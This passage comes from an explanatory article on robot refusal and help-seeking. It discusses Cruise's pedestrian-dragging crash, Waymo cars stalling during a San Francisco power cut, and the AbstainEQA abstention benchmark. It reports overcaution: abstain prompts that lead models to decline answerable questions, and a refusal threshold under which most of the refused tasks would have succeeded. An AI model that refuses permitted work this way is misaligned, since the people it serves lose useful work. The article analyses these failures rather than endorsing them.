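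After stopping, the car moved again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. Koopman puts the pause at about a twentieth of a second. According to Cruise, a mapping error contributed, because the software didn't register that the car was already in the outermost lane. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. It could have gone up to 100 feet, but a spinning wheel triggered a stop. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but didn't identify them.

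Pulling over is often right because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design. But dragging a person is far worse than blocking a lane. If clearing the lane gains 1 point and dragging a person loses 10,000, the car should move only if the probability that nobody is underneath is above 0.9999. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the software has located every pedestrian nearby.

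Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed put in this situation. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A designer who judged the pullover rule by ordinary driving would probably never see it fail.

### When every car asks at once

Waiting for remote assistance works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. It doesn't say how many people were answering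 the requests.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, as Wang reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Some cars stopped more than once, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so fewer than 1,600 cars were involved. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

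The overload also affected the phone line for emergency services. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

One helper for every 50 cars can be ample on a normal day. In a made-up fleet of 1,000 cars with 20 helpers, suppose each request takes a helper one minute and each car asks for help once every 100 minutes on average. Then an average of ten requests arrive per minute, leaving half the helpers free. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute less than 0.2% of the time.

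Suppose a power cut triples the rate at which each car requests help. Thirty requests arrive per minute, but the helpers can answer only 20. The queue grows by ten cars a minute at first, then more slowly because waiting cars don't send new requests. After an hour, about 280 cars are standing in the street, and a new request takes about 14 minutes to reach a helper. Keeping up would take more than 30 helpers, compared with the ten who are busy on a normal day. A help line staffed on the assumption that cars need help independently will fail when a single event makes them all uncertain at once.

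Under a rule like KnowNo's, a robot asks for help whenever more than one option remains, regardless of how many other robots are waiting. Stalled cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that clearing the gridlock could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistance system handles each car separately.

However, when several doubts have the same cause, the same answer often resolves them all. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This resembles the earlier remedy for dim kitchens, which was to represent the cause as a separate fact. But when cars ask fewer questions, people also check fewer of their decisions. Judging whether the change is safe would require knowing how often a person's answer had stopped a car from making a mistake, a figure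 Waymo's account doesn't include.

During the power cut, Waymo also suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. A car at a dark junction reaches a safe state by parking at the kerb, not by waiting in the traffic lane.

### Declining to answer

A system can refuse sensibly only if it detects that it lacks evidence. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present AbstainEQA, a benchmark that tests this in embodied agents (AI systems that perceive and move through a physical or simulated space). They first had 50 people watch videos of indoor scenes and write 500 questions for a robot. Annotators then tried to answer the questions from the videos and judged that 32.4% called for abstention. The share may differ for people who live with a robot and give it orders, since these questions came from people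 watching videos.

The benchmark itself pairs 1,636 questions that an agent should decline with 1,636 that it can answer. In the main test, agents worked from recorded views. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and humans declined:

| Reason to decline | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing information | who put the vase on the table | 86% | 99% |
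| needs physical action | what is inside the box | 61% | 99% |
| false premise | what an absent teddy bear is made of | 40% | 94% |
| matter of taste | whether a painting is beautiful | 15% | 75% |
| unclear reference | what is on "the white cabinet", when there are several | 4% | 89% |
| all questions | | 43% | 91% |

GPT-5 declined 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. GPT-4o judged which replies counted as declining, and it missed 15% of the true cases in a check against human labels, so the models' real scores may be a few points higher. Those misses are far too few to explain a gap of almost 50 points. Newer models may do better.

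Telling a model that it may abstain makes it decline more questions, but does not make it better at choosing which ones to decline. With such a prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 76% of the unanswerable questions instead of 29%, while its score for correct answers fell from 63% to 46%. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explores buildings declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but only half of the questions it declined were unanswerable. Since half of the questions are unanswerable, a program that declined every question would do about as well.

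Training on examples raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 27% to 83%, but training with randomised images also produced 83%, so the model had learned to recognise the wording of the questions. A simple classifier that used only the words was right 86% of the time. This is partly a weakness of the benchmark, and Wu and colleagues plan to ask identical questions about different scenes. A mug robot needs to judge from the image whether a question can be answered, because "Is the mug clean?" has an answer when the camera is above the mug and may have none when it is at the side.

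An agent that could move around also wasted effort on unclear questions. Its success at reaching the right place fell from 77% to 61%, and it processed 43% more images. Some searches ended too early and others went on too long. An agent that doesn't recognise a question as unanswerable can waste time even if it never gives a wrong answer.

### Judging a refusal rule

To evaluate a robot's refusals, a designer needs to know not only the share of cases it declines correctly, but also how much harm the refusals prevent, how many useful tasks go undone, how much work falls to helpers, and what state the robot is in after it stops.

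To measure the harm avoided, engineers have to find out what the refused plans would have done, for example by running them in simulation. In the hundred made-up tasks used earlier to compare thresholds, a cut-off of 0.8 refuses 40 tasks, of which 16 would have failed. Refusing 40 tasks at random would prevent only about eight failures, so the confidence scores help identify tasks that would fail. But the other 24 refused tasks would have succeeded, and the designer should count them as a loss.

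The load on helpers in the worst hour matters more than the daily average. A test should trigger the same uncertainty in many robots at once, for instance by darkening all their images, and measure how long the last robot waits for help. It should also include a helper who doesn't answer, because the robot needs a fallback when its question times out.

The designer can check what state the robot would leave behind if it stopped after each action in the plan. In the four-step mug plan, stopping after the first action leaves the cupboard door open, and stopping after the second leaves a mug in the gripper. Stopping while washing may leave the tap running. The planner can check that the robot will have a way to recover before it acts, for example by requiring a free spot on the counter before it picks up the mug. Without a way to recover, a robot can get stuck with a full gripper, as the simulated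 moon rover did.
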